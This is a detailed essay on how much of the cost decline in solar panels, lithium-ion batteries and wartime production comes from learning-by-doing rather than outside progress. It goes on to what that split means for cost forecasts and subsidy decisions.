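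On an experience curve with a slope of 0.32, or a 20% fall in cost per doubling, learning-by-doing accounts for only 0.022 of the slope when the shares are weighted by percentage declines. That is a learning rate of 1.5%. Learning-by-doing, scale and half of the research together account for about 0.21, or a 13% fall per doubling. An analyst who used the smaller figure to judge a subsidy for solar panels would leave out most of the cost reduction from the extra sales.

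The demand total is also less sensitive than the learning-by-doing share to how the analyst assigns the variables. It ranges from 53% to 70% across the alternatives, while the learning-by-doing share nearly triples. Moving part of the saving from research to learning-by-doing changes the demand total by only half as much, because half of the research saving already counts as demand-driven.

The assumption that companies did half of the useful research matters much more. Demand would account for 29% of the decline if private research had achieved nothing, and 88% if companies had done all the useful research. Overall spending on clean energy research is weak evidence about solar panels, and a dollar of public research may not have had the same effect as a dollar of private research.

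The 60% is better read as the contribution of market growth. Kavlak and colleagues attribute it to policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, but governments did not cause all of that growth. According to Nemet, sales of panels for telephone relay stations, homes far from the grid, calculators and watches kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, largely without help from government programmes. Kavlak and colleagues did not estimate how many panels companies would have sold without the policies.

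### What came from other industries

Kavlak and colleagues also estimated an upper limit for progress that came from outside the solar industry. They added the contributions of the silicon price (16%), wafer area (11%) and factory costs at a fixed plant size (−4%) to get 23%.

This upper limit is doubtful because it includes the last of the three variables, which raised cost overall and so lowers the total. Without that variable, the sum is 27%. The limit also leaves out efficiency and silicon use, even though other industries contributed to both.

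A later study shows that such borrowing was common. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations that affected the cost of solar panels or their installation, and traces each to the industry that first used it. Several important panel innovations came from chip making, including the method of pulling large single crystals from molten silicon. For most of the innovations, the solar industry also had to adapt the borrowed tool or process.

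The study acknowledges that a list like this cannot show how much borrowing lowered costs, because the innovations differ greatly in importance. The list does weaken the case for treating efficiency improvements as entirely the solar industry's own work. Some of the research that Kavlak and colleagues counted as demand-driven in 2018 may have depended on progress that demand for solar panels did not cause.

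### Lithium-ion batteries

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the same method to cylindrical cells of one standard size, which avoids much of the confusion from a changing mix of products. They collected more than 1,000 records of materials, prices and factories, and divided the cost of a cell into twelve parts. They estimate that the cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000 to $210 in 2010–2015.

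| Change | Share of decline | Range from uncertainty in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More charge stored in a cell of the same size | 38% | 34–43% |
| Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode | 18% | 14–22% |
| Larger plants and lower factory costs at a fixed plant size | 14% | 1–26% |

A cell needs one can and one pass through the factory however much energy it holds, so storing more charge in it lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour. Using more of the charge that the cathode could store accounted for another 9.5% of the saving. Yield, which represented learning-by-doing in the solar panel study, contributed only 2%, although the yield data were poor.

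Ziegler and colleagues attribute most of the decline in lithium-ion battery costs to public and private research, chiefly in chemistry and materials science, and a smaller part to economies of scale. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that the price of cylindrical cells fell 24% with each doubling of cumulative output. As with solar panels, the experience curve can be steep even if learning-by-doing in the narrow sense contributes little.

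The battery study explains less of the price decline than its cost figures suggest. The average price in 1995–2000 was $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the estimated cost, but the price had fallen to about $990 by 2000. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that most of their cost data for that period come from around 2000. If so, the results largely describe changes after 2000 and leave the steep price decline of the late 1990s unexplained.

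Falling prices for all materials contributed 39% of the savings. As with silicon, demand may have caused some of these declines, but the equation treats them as given because it covers only what happens inside the cell factory. The more a manufacturer buys from others, the more of its industry's progress appears as cheaper inputs.

*How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) fits a separate experience curve to each of the main materials in a lithium-ion cell. Every material had a lower learning rate than whole cells, which averaged about 21%. The study attributes the difference to engineering advances. This is consistent with the decomposition, in which cells became cheaper both because materials cost less and because each kilowatt-hour needed less material and less factory work.

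### Whole solar installations

In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) extended the method from solar panels to complete installations. They separated hardware from "soft technology", the processes of deployment, such as designing the system and managing the supply chain. According to MIT News, improvements in soft technology accounted for only 10–15% of the total decline in cost, and better hardware for the rest.

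Installers may still have learned from experience. Nemet expects learning-by-doing to matter more in installation than in making panels, and to be more local. A world average can hide this learning if installers in one country gain little from experience in another. As panels get cheaper, installation makes up more of the total cost, so a learning rate estimated from panel prices becomes a poorer guide to what the buyer will pay.

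## Using demand shocks that falling costs did not cause

The engineering breakdown of solar panel costs still relies on a judgement about how much of each saving came from extra demand. Researchers can measure that effect more directly from a sudden change in demand, as long as falling costs did not cause the change. They have used wars and subsidies for this purpose.

The shock has to move output for reasons unrelated to cost. Otherwise the analyst will mistake the effect of low prices on sales for the effect of sales on cost. The shock also has to interrupt steady growth, because steady growth cannot separate learning from outside progress even when its cause is unrelated to cost. Suppose a government's orders raise a product's cumulative output by 10% a month while unit cost falls 4% a month. The equation p = h + b·g then allows many answers, from b = 0.4 with no outside progress to b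 = 0 with outside progress of 4% a month. If the government cuts its orders, so that cumulative output grows only 2% a month and cost falls 2.4% a month, only one answer fits. Growth has slowed by 8 points and the cost decline by 1.6 points, so b is 1.6/8, or 0.2, and h is 2% a month.

### American war production

The Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and military output later levelled off and fell. Lafond and colleagues cite the rules for awarding contracts as evidence that cost did not drive the orders. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria, but in March 1942 the government replaced them with three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

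They assembled three sets of data. The labour data consist of 152 series of monthly hours per unit, each for one product or for one product at one plant. Aircraft account for 124 of the series and ships for 5, and the other 23 come from Ford's archives. The unit-cost data give the costs of 523 military products at an early and a late date, often August 1942 and August 1945. They come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The contract-price data are price indices for the branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945.

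The unit-cost data cover only two dates per product, so they can measure learning only by comparing products. If one product's cumulative output doubles while another's grows eightfold over the same three years, the second product has had two more doublings, and any extra fall in its cost is evidence of learning.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how a drop in output helps separate learning from other causes. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month that September, fell steeply by the spring of 1944 and then partly recovered. Labour hours per car fell more or less continuously throughout, so economies of scale can't explain the decline in hours. Steady outside progress would also have kept lowering the hours, but it would have made the experience curve steeper after output dropped, because each doubling of cumulative output then took longer and would have brought a larger saving.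 The actual curve is roughly a straight line, as expected if learning lowered the hours.

Using the full data, Lafond and colleagues regressed changes in cost on changes in cumulative output, with and without a time trend. With the trend, the coefficients on experience are −0.217 for labour hours, −0.055 for unit costs and −0.106 for contract prices. The table lists them as b, with standard errors after the ± sign.

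| Data | b without a trend | b with a trend | Learning rate with a trend | Trend's share of the cost decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour hours | 0.253 ± 0.020 | 0.217 ± 0.022 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.098 ± 0.015 | 0.055 ± 0.017 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.189 ± 0.024 | 0.106 ± 0.045 | 7% | 54% |

The rate of output had little or no effect on cost once the regressions included experience and time.

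These figures come from the 2020 working paper. In the article published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues again conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". The article's supplement, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, repeats the average monthly cost declines on which the shares are based, 6.6% for labour hours and 0.8% for contract prices and unit costs.

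The trend in the labour data is 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. Productivity in American business grew about 1% a year in Nordhaus's figures, so this trend is not ordinary technical progress. It probably includes new machinery and methods that spread between plants, both of which the war effort encouraged. Because the trend includes every influence except experience with the particular product, the enormous rise in total demand may have caused some of it.

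### Why adding a trend changed the estimates less than Nordhaus's

When Nordhaus added a time trend to his regression for American business, his estimate of b rose almost eightfold and its margin of error grew thirtyfold. In the wartime labour data, b fell by only a seventh and its standard error hardly changed. The other two estimates fell by almost half but kept the expected sign and a plausible size.

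Lafond and colleagues attribute the difference to wartime output, which was much less steady than output in Nordhaus's industries. The correlation between cumulative output and time was 0.81 in the labour data, 0.59 in the unit-cost data and 0.86 in the contract-price data. Such correlations were all above 0.90 in Lieberman's study of chemicals. Pooling many products also helps, because each one's output surged and fell at a different time.

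The estimates also illustrate Nordhaus's formula, β = b + h/g. In the labour data, cumulative output grew 20.1% a month, so the formula predicts an observed slope of 0.217 + 0.022/0.201, or about 0.33. An ordinary experience curve fitted to the same data has a slope of 0.326, which is the familiar 20% learning rate. The formula predicts slopes of 0.22 for contract prices and 0.11 for unit costs, and the ordinary curves give 0.21 and 0.10. The agreement is partly automatic, because the regression splits the average cost decline between the same two terms. The ordinary curve overstates b by half in the labour data and by 80–95% in the other two datasets.

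The answer to Nordhaus is much weaker for individual products. Lafond and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each of the 118 labour series with at least ten observations. They report that most estimates of b changed little when they added a trend, but the correlation between the estimates with and without the trend was only 0.37. It fell to 0.16 when they allowed for output before the data begin. Both correlations are higher than Nordhaus's 0.009, but the wartime data still give a more reliable estimate of the average learning coefficient than of the coefficient for any particular product.

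### How well the wartime estimates hold up

Labour hours fell about eight times as fast as unit costs, partly because most of the labour series come from the rapidly improving aircraft industry and probably also because of new machinery. Lafond and colleagues had no capital figures for individual products, so the labour estimate may overstate learning, as early estimates did for the Liberty ships. The unit-cost estimate, a learning rate of about 4%, is therefore a better guide to what a buyer saves.

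There are also no monthly research figures for each product. Wartime research grew very fast, and if it lowered costs, it probably inflated the estimates of both learning and the trend. Lafond and colleagues doubt this matters much, because military research mostly aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones, and better weapons may cost more to make. The argument is reasonable, but they could not test it.

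They also had to estimate how much of each product American factories had made before the war. For aircraft, they reasoned that manufacturers had built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited every model with prior output equal to 20% of its wartime total. Manufacturers built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters during the war and none before it, but the rule credits the model with 136 prior airplanes. Treating experience with other airplanes as experience with this one is sensible for a new fighter, but the amount is arbitrary.

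The contract-price result depends heavily on the estimates of prior output. If they were all 20 times too high, the time trend would explain the whole decline in contract prices and the learning effect would be close to zero. An error of a factor of two would not change the main conclusion. Lafond and colleagues think errors larger than a factor of five are very unlikely, and that the trend could explain more than about 70% of the decline only if the estimates were changed implausibly.

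Inflation could push the trend's share above 60%. It is unclear whether the handbook's unit costs are in current dollars, and Lafond and colleagues did not adjust them. If they are, and general prices rose about 6% a year, inflation hid almost 0.5 percentage points of the monthly fall in real cost. Adding it back raises the trend's share to about 75%. The estimate of b would stay the same, because steady inflation affects only the trend. Controlling for wholesale prices also left the experience coefficients largely unchanged. For a subsidy decision, b is therefore safer to use than the split between learning and time.

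The estimates are more sensitive to the timing of learning. When Lafond and colleagues replaced cumulative output with its value a month earlier, b in the labour data fell from 0.217 to 0.109 and the trend rose from 2.2% to 3.6% a month, so the trend accounted for about 55% of the decline instead of a third. If learning takes time to show up in finished products, the earlier value should have at least as large an effect. The drop in b suggests that part of the same-month estimate reflects something other than accumulated experience, perhaps short-lived effects of a busy month. But the evidence is mixed, because the estimate stayed at about 0.22 when they instrumented cumulative output with its earlier value, which should remove some such errors.

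The contract-price result is the least secure. The main regressions all assume that outside progress was equally fast for every product. In an online appendix regression that gives each War Department branch its own trend, b for contract prices falls from 0.106 to −0.004, with a standard error of 0.083, while the labour estimate hardly changes, at 0.210. The standard error is too large to rule out the original contract-price figure, but the contract prices provide no independent evidence of learning. The unit-cost data cannot be used to test the assumption, because they record only one cost change per product, which a separate trend for each product would absorb.

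Products also differed widely. The Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, paid rising prices throughout the war. Lafond and colleagues left it out of the contract-price regressions because its curve looked so different from the rest. Factories had made such goods in large numbers before the war, so there was probably less to learn. But leaving out the one clear exception makes the results look more uniform than they were. Lafond and colleagues conclude that extra demand is likely to lower a product's cost only if that cost has fallen with experience in the past.

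Wartime conditions limit how far the results apply today. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of its 6,981 airplanes, whereas makers of solar panels and batteries keep changing theirs. Most contracts allowed the government to renegotiate the price once it knew the actual cost, which gave suppliers little reason to cut costs. Learning might have been faster under ordinary competition, or slower, because few peacetime industries work at full capacity for three years.

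The economist Alexander Field argues that the mass production of ships, aircraft and munitions had little relevance after the war, because the mix of products and the prices of inputs were unique to the war years. He finds that the productivity of American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948. This suggests that much of what the plants learned was of little use for anything else, though it is compatible with a learning effect in making bombers. A subsidy for a product that buyers will abandon when the subsidy ends could also produce learning with little later use.

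### Pressure as well as practice

The war determined how many aircraft the military needed, but officials chose which plants would build them. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, argues that they preferred plants they expected to deliver quickly. Plants that received more orders would then have improved faster even if the orders had no effect. He reports clear signs of this in ordinary learning regressions, where the plants that later produced more were already on different productivity paths. The objection applies directly to most of the labour series in the study by Lafond and colleagues, because those series track individual plants. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their assumption at the firm level, but think the government had little choice of plants because nearly all capacity was in use.

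Ilzetzki uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a plant's output but has no other connection with its productivity. His instrument for each plant and month is the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all other plants produced. When the military wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, output tended to rise at every bomber plant, including those with no special advantage. Leaving out the plant's own output prevents its own success from affecting the instrument. The method would still fail if some improvement spread through all the bomber plants at once and led the military to order more bombers. Ilzetzki argues from the historical record that strategy and battlefield events determined the mix of aircraft.

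He measured productivity as aircraft output relative to the labour and capital a plant used, and adjusted for how intensively it used its equipment. This answers the objection that new machinery explains the fall in labour hours. Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. That figure relates productivity to new orders rather than to cumulative output, so it is not a learning coefficient.

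In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60–100% more in plants that had been using their capacity most heavily at the beginning of the war. Ilzetzki used several measures of capacity strain, including the number of shifts, weekly hours per worker and local labour shortages. This remains the main finding in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Ilzetzki 2024).

He also found that in the six months after a rise in demand, strained plants shifted about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers, while plants with spare capacity did not outsource more. Strained plants did better at limiting absences and resignations. Weaker evidence, from news reports and company accounts, suggests they were also more likely to replace custom building with production lines.

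In an ordinary learning curve, the thousandth airplane lowers costs by the same amount whether the plant is half empty or running three shifts. If Ilzetzki is right, the effect of extra demand depends on how hard it is for a plant to meet. A company with idle machines can fill a new order without changing anything. This agrees with Mishina's account of the B-17 plant, and it implies that a subsidy may lower costs less in an industry with too many factories, such as solar panels in 2024, than past learning rates suggest. That inference is uncertain, however, because it extends a finding about wartime aircraft to other industries. Discussing an early version of Ilzetzki's paper, Chodorow-Reich (2021) pointed out that very tight labour markets are rare, which makes the finding hard to check elsewhere.

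### Subsidies as the shock

Governments that subsidise buyers also change demand, and they do it more often than they fight world wars. Suppose two battery makers have the same costs, and the main customer of one sells cars in a country that introduces a subsidy. After some years that battery maker has 40% more cumulative output than it would otherwise have had, and its costs are 5% lower than its rival's. The estimated learning coefficient is the ratio of the two differences on a logarithmic scale:

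b = ln(1/0.95) / ln(1.40) ≈ 0.15

This ratio measures the effect of demand only if the subsidy affects cost solely through output. If the same government also gave the company cheap loans that lowered its costs by 2%, extra output lowered costs by only about 3%, and b is about 0.09. The error is much larger when the subsidy hardly affects sales. If the subsidy had raised cumulative output by only 4%, the loans alone would add 0.5 to the estimate, which is more than most learning coefficients.

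The timing and size of the subsidy also must not depend on cost. If a government introduces a subsidy because it expects a technology to get cheap, or cuts one because panels have become cheap, the cost decline has caused the change in subsidy. Data that vary across companies, countries or products are more useful than a single worldwide series, because a time trend can then account for whatever affected everyone. The battery study by Barwick and colleagues meets most of these conditions.

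Solar panels are a harder case because a few large companies sell everywhere. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) studies 15 manufacturers that together had about 70% of the market for conventional panels from 2010 to 2015. It treats subsidies in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world as changes in demand. Many of these subsidies were feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar electricity and so do not change the price of the panel.

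To estimate how many panels buyers would have bought without subsidies, Gerarden also needed to know how they respond to price. That requires an instrument that changes cost but not demand. He used the prices of polysilicon, silver and aluminium, and separately the prices of panels in other regions. Polysilicon is a doubtful choice because demand for panels can raise its price. But leaving it out made the instruments too weak in at least one region, and the estimated response of German buyers to a 1% price cut rose from about 2.5% more panels to 4.4%. Gerarden based his main results on panel prices in other regions, which are valid instruments only if demand did not surge in several regions at once for reasons other than the subsidies.

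He then built a model in which manufacturers pay a fixed cost, which he estimates at about $109 million, to try to raise the efficiency of their panels. Companies did this slightly less than once a year. Without subsidies they would have expected lower sales, so they would have had less reason to pay. In the model, removing all subsidies cuts panel sales over the six years by 51% if costs are held at their actual levels and by 78% if costs can respond. Panel prices fall about a third as much as they do with subsidies.

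Most of that price effect comes from an assumption. Higher efficiency explained only 3–32% of the decline in production costs, and efficiency is the only kind of progress in the model. Gerarden assumed that, without the subsidies, all other savings would have shrunk in the same proportion as efficiency gains, and he calls the result "somewhat speculative". If only efficiency responds to demand, the total benefits of the subsidies are 4% higher than if demand had no effect on innovation. With the extrapolation, they are 116–139% higher. The model supports the claim that demand leads to some innovation, but it is much weaker evidence of how far demand lowered the price of panels.

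Gerarden also estimates that 86% of the additional panel sales from innovation induced by German subsidies were outside Germany. A study comparing German costs or prices with those of other countries would therefore find almost no effect, even if the subsidies had lowered costs everywhere. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, likewise note that subsidies can have positive global effects in industries whose benefits cross borders.

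The same problem affects comparisons within one country. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) covers 78 solar subsidies that Chinese cities had introduced by 2020. It compares each city that adopted a subsidy with a weighted combination of cities that never did, with weights chosen so that the two had similar trends beforehand. Subsidies raised a city's solar patenting by 64% on average. Subsidies for production and innovation affected local industry more than subsidies for installing panels.

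This is weak evidence that demand matters less than supply. When a city subsidises installation, its residents can buy panels from factories in other cities, including cities in the comparison group. The comparison between cities leaves out the benefit to those factories, and may even subtract it. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built a model of trade and the spread of knowledge between cities. In the model, the subsidies together account for half of the fall in solar prices, and subsidies for innovation give the most benefit for their cost. That half includes the effect of direct support for factories and laboratories, so it is not an estimate of learning from demand.

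Subsidies for one country's producers can also discourage rivals elsewhere from innovating. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025), a preliminary study of companies' patents, finds that the extra competition from subsidised Chinese producers had a negative effect on innovation and may slow it worldwide in the long run. A shock that lowers prices now could therefore slow later progress, which a comparison over a few years would miss.

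Solar installation is a more local business, so local differences in experience are more informative. Bradt estimates that when a Californian installer's cumulative output rises 1%, its installation-specific costs fall 0.7%, and that other installers benefit too. A b of 0.7 means a learning rate of 38%, near the top of the usual range, but it applies only to installation, not to the price of the panels. In his model, a state subsidy for buyers increased solar adoption by only 4%. Even with a steep learning curve, a subsidy that adds few sales may not lower costs much. Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Equity in Transition*, also finds that learning spreads between installers of rooftop panels in the United States.

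Even a valid demand shock measures only the total progress that demand causes. Dividing that total among its causes requires a second shock that changes one cause without changing sales, such as research grants awarded to companies by lottery. The Chinese subsidies nearly provided one, but every city that supported innovation also supported production, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues had to use their model to separate the effects of the two kinds of support.

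## Choosing a learning rate for a forecast or a subsidy decision

Suppose a technology's cumulative output has been growing 20% a year and its unit cost falling 8% a year, both as logarithmic rates. In model A, experience causes the whole decline, so b is 0.4 and h is zero. In model B, experience causes half of it, so b is 0.2 and h is 4% a year. Both models fit the past equally well. The table gives unit cost ten years from now as a fraction of today's.

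| Growth of cumulative output | Model A (all learning) | Model B (half learning) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% a year, as before | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40% a year | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10% a year | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Production stops | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A forecaster who expects growth to continue can use either model, but a government considering a subsidy that would double growth has to choose between them, because the subsidy lowers cost in ten years by 55% under model A and by 33% under model B.

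Published forecasts often vary the growth rate without considering why costs fall. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, predicts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if payload grows 13.3% a year. If cumulative payload grows at that modest rate, cost falls by about 60% with each doubling, far more than the 5–40% typical of other products. A decline that steep probably includes causes other than the amount launched, such as the arrival of reusable rockets. The study also has cautious and optimistic scenarios with different payload growth, and if part of the decline comes from outside progress, the cost forecasts in those two scenarios are too far apart.

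### How accurate the forecasts are

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and compared the predictions with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a simple time trend was nearly as accurate.

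A formula using only the current rate of output did worse over short periods, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign of learning in addition to economies of scale. But the time trend, which doesn't use output data, also beat that formula, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes.

They also tested an equation with both learning and a time trend, the same form as Nordhaus's cost equation. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Even an equation that correctly describes what lowers costs can forecast poorly, because data from one technology are rarely enough to estimate b and h separately.

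Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show typical forecast errors rather than 95% limits, so a cost outside them would not be surprising.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the expected error of a time trend and tested it on 53 technologies. Lafond and colleagues extended it to Wright's law. They used six years of data at a time to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the formula implied. In simplified form, the standard deviation of the error in log cost is

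σ · √(1.37 · (n + n²/N))

Here σ is the scatter of yearly changes in log cost, n is the number of years ahead and N is the number of yearly changes in the data. The n inside the brackets represents future shocks, and n²/N represents error in the estimated slope. The factor of 1.37 allows for shocks that partly carry over into the next year.

For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and the data cover 40 yearly changes, which gives a ten-year forecast a standard deviation of 0.60. The 95% range runs from less than a third of the central forecast to more than three times it. If the technology in the opening example were equally volatile, the 95% range for its cost in ten years would be 0.14 to 1.45 times today's cost. This uncertainty is much larger than the difference between models A and B in any row of the table.

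A subsidy decision compares cost with the subsidy to cost without it. A silicon shortage would raise both by a similar percentage, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison. An error in b changes the estimated effect of the subsidy, so separating learning from other causes matters more for a subsidy decision than for a forecast.

Wright's law also can't forecast the cost of a technology that nobody yet sells, because its cumulative output is zero. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production, as researchers created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their sample doesn't show how common such early improvement is. They say that researchers still need to measure how much these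 mechanisms contribute once production begins.

### What happened after the forecasts

Several published assessments of solar power were too pessimistic, including Nemet's 2005 engineering model. Nagy and colleagues, by contrast, kept the long-run trend in their forecast even though solar costs had risen shortly before, because industry experts expected the rise to be brief. Costs then fell steeply, as the company accounts in Pillai's study show.

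In *Clean Energy Technologies*, the energy economist William Hogan (2015) assumed that solar electricity cost 2.4 times as much as fossil electricity and could never fall below 0.9 times the fossil price. He found that without a charge for pollution, the best policy was to wait "essentially forever" before building solar plants on a large scale. *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity* (Newbery, 2018) described solar power as already commercially viable in very sunny places such as Mexico and Chile. This isn't a strict test of Hogan's analysis, because he used American costs and because heavy subsidies had paid for much of solar's growth in between.

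Hogan's cost floor had a large effect on the result. He assumed that outside progress lowered cost by 5% a year. If this decline applies only to the part of the cost above the floor, solar power takes about 54 years to match the fossil price, compared with about 18 years without the floor.

It is reasonable to limit how far costs can fall in a long forecast, and Newbery also includes a minimum cost. Suppose the floor is 20% of today's cost and the rest falls 20% per doubling. After ten doublings, cost is 29% of today's, compared with 11% without a floor. The analyst should be able to identify what sets the floor, as fuel does for coal-fired electricity. Henze (2023), a master's thesis on how climate models set learning rates and cost floors, concludes that the cost of reaching net zero emissions is probably overestimated.

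Battery prices have fallen more slowly since 2023 than the earlier trend predicted. Extending the average rate of decline in BloombergNEF's survey from 2010 to 2023 would have predicted about $90 per kilowatt-hour for 2026, but the actual price was $117, 30% higher. If batteries are about as volatile as solar panels, this error is within one standard deviation for a three-year forecast. It is a poor reason to abandon the long-run trend, but a forecast without a range would have misled a carmaker planning its costs.

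### The full cost of a unit made today

If experience lowers cost, a unit made today makes every later unit slightly cheaper. Its full cost, which economists call total marginal cost, is what the factory pays to make it minus the present value of those later savings. Nordhaus warns that energy models underestimate this cost when their value of b is too high.

The full cost has a simple formula if output grows steadily and the extra unit doesn't change later output:

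1. One more unit today adds one unit to cumulative output in every later year. It lowers the cost of each later unit by b·c/Y.
2. The industry makes Q units a year, so it saves b·c·Q/Y a year. Since Q/Y = g under steady growth, the saving is b·g·c.
3. Unit cost falls at a rate of h + b·g, and the value of future savings falls at the discount rate, r. The present value of each year's saving therefore shrinks at r + h + b·g.
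4. Adding up all future years gives a total saving of c·b·g / (r + h + b·g).

Subtracting this from the current cost gives

full cost = c · (r + h) / (r + h + b·g)

The table in Nordhaus's 2009 working paper gives much larger savings. These are the cuts for b = 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, with no outside progress:

| Growth of output | Cut in full cost, Nordhaus's 2009 table | Cut from the formula |
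| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 51% | 11% |
| 10% a year | 39% | 29% |

Nordhaus concluded from his figures that models could easily underestimate costs by a factor of two. The 2009 table probably contains a calculation error. At a 5% discount rate, the cut is smaller when growth is faster, although he writes that the cut increases with growth. The 5% and 10% columns are also almost identical, although doubling the discount rate should make future savings much less valuable. He calculated the savings over 200 years, which omits later savings and would make the cuts smaller.

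Nordhaus's later versions agree with the formula. For b = 0.3, 10% growth and a 5% discount rate, the 2009 table puts the full cost at 47.5% of the current cost, but his summary for the 2010 workshop gives 63%, as the formula does. For a learning rate of 20%, his 2014 article, as Hogan reports it, puts the full cost 24%, 16% and 9% below the current cost at discount rates of 3%, 5% and 10%. The formula gives the same figures if output grows 3% a year and there is no outside progress. Analysts should use these later results, not the 2009 table.

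Learning may justify a large subsidy for a young technology if the learning rate is correct. Hogan concludes from the 2014 figures that reasonable learning rates justify only small subsidies, but 3% growth is slow for a new technology. With the same 20% learning rate and a 5% discount rate, the cut is 56% if output grows 20% a year. No industry can grow that fast forever, but the cut is still about 50% if growth drops to 3% after ten years.

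An error in b carries over directly to the size of the subsidy. Because h + b·g is the observed rate of cost decline, p, the cut can also be written as

b·g / (r + p)

The analyst can observe g and p, so their values stay fixed when b changes, and doubling b doubles the cut. At a 5% discount rate, the cut is 62% in model A and 31% in model B.

Nordhaus gives an example in which the true b is 0.1 but a biased regression gives 0.3. With output growing 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, the formula gives a cut of 50% instead of 25%, so he finds that the analyst overestimates the cut by a factor of two. This calculation leaves out the outside progress that caused the bias. For the slope to be 0.3, outside progress, h, must be 2% a year. That progress makes later units cheaper anyway, so learning saves less. The true cut is then only 17%, and the analyst overestimates it by a factor of three.

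The future savings from learning are the most that learning can justify as a subsidy, because producers keep some of the benefit. If a battery maker expects its own costs to fall as it gains experience, it already has a reason to sell more now. Hogan assumes that producers capture half of the savings, which halves the justified subsidy.

### The dispute over subsidies

Newbery assumes that past learning rates will continue and argues that each installation benefits everyone who builds one later. Intense competition prevents manufacturers from keeping those benefits, so too few people buy early unless governments pay them to. Early support is also cheap because doubling cumulative output from 1 gigawatt costs far less than doubling it from 100, although each doubling lowers unit cost by the same percentage.

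This reasoning alone would favour expanding as fast as possible. Newbery therefore limits the growth rate, because factories take time to build and know-how takes time to spread. He also assumes that the best sites fill up, so new panels produce less valuable electricity. In most of his cases, investing in solar panels faster than at present was worth the cost to the world. The result was less favourable for onshore wind, which has lower learning and growth rates. Neuhoff's earlier study, which prompted Newbery's paper, was pessimistic about solar power, but panels were much more expensive then.

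Other studies show how much conclusions about subsidies depend on whether experience actually lowers costs. *Learning by Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California* assumes that it does and finds that the best subsidies are about as large as those California had recently introduced. Without learning, the environmental benefits don't justify those subsidies. Menzilcioğlu examines the criticism that rooftop solar subsidies in the United States mostly help wealthier households, and reaches a different conclusion after including learning and cleaner air.

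Nordhaus objects that studies like these take their learning rates from simple experience curves, which usually overstate b. He accepts that learning can justify a subsidy, and calculates that in his example a 37% subsidy would be efficient in a perfectly competitive economy with perfect information and no lobbying. But he worries that real governments would set such subsidies using inflated estimates of b.

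Hogan adds the option of "learning by waiting", letting progress elsewhere lower the cost before buying on a large scale. Suppose the technology in the opening example costs twice as much as its competitor. If output keeps growing 20% a year, the costs become equal after about nine years in both models. If everyone stops buying, they become equal after 17 years in model B and never in model A. The value of waiting therefore depends on h, which is missing from the experience curve. Waiting also works only if the progress comes from elsewhere, because research funded by sales would stop when sales stop.

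Learning that spreads between companies doesn't always strengthen the case for subsidies. Bradt points out that such spillovers weaken each installer's reason to expand, since its rivals benefit too. Subsidies can correct this only if they increase sales.

An overestimated b also does more damage when a government has to choose between technologies. In a model by Way and colleagues, concentrating investment makes one technology cheaper faster, while spreading it protects against a technology that improves less than expected. When learning is strong, two very different plans can both be good, one built around each technology, and a small change in a learning rate or discount rate can change which is best. A planner who uses a corrected b for one technology and a raw slope for its rival could easily choose the wrong one.

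### New technologies with little data

Few new technologies have enough production history to estimate even the observed slope, so analysts borrow a learning rate from similar products. They also have to decide whose output counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this choice matters for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

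The core of an electrolyser is its stack. Alkaline stacks are an established design made of fairly cheap materials, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, almost all of them alkaline machines in the chlorine industry, and about 1 gigawatt of that is PEM. If experience with either design lowers the cost of both, PEM starts from about 24 gigawatts of experience; otherwise it starts from about 1.

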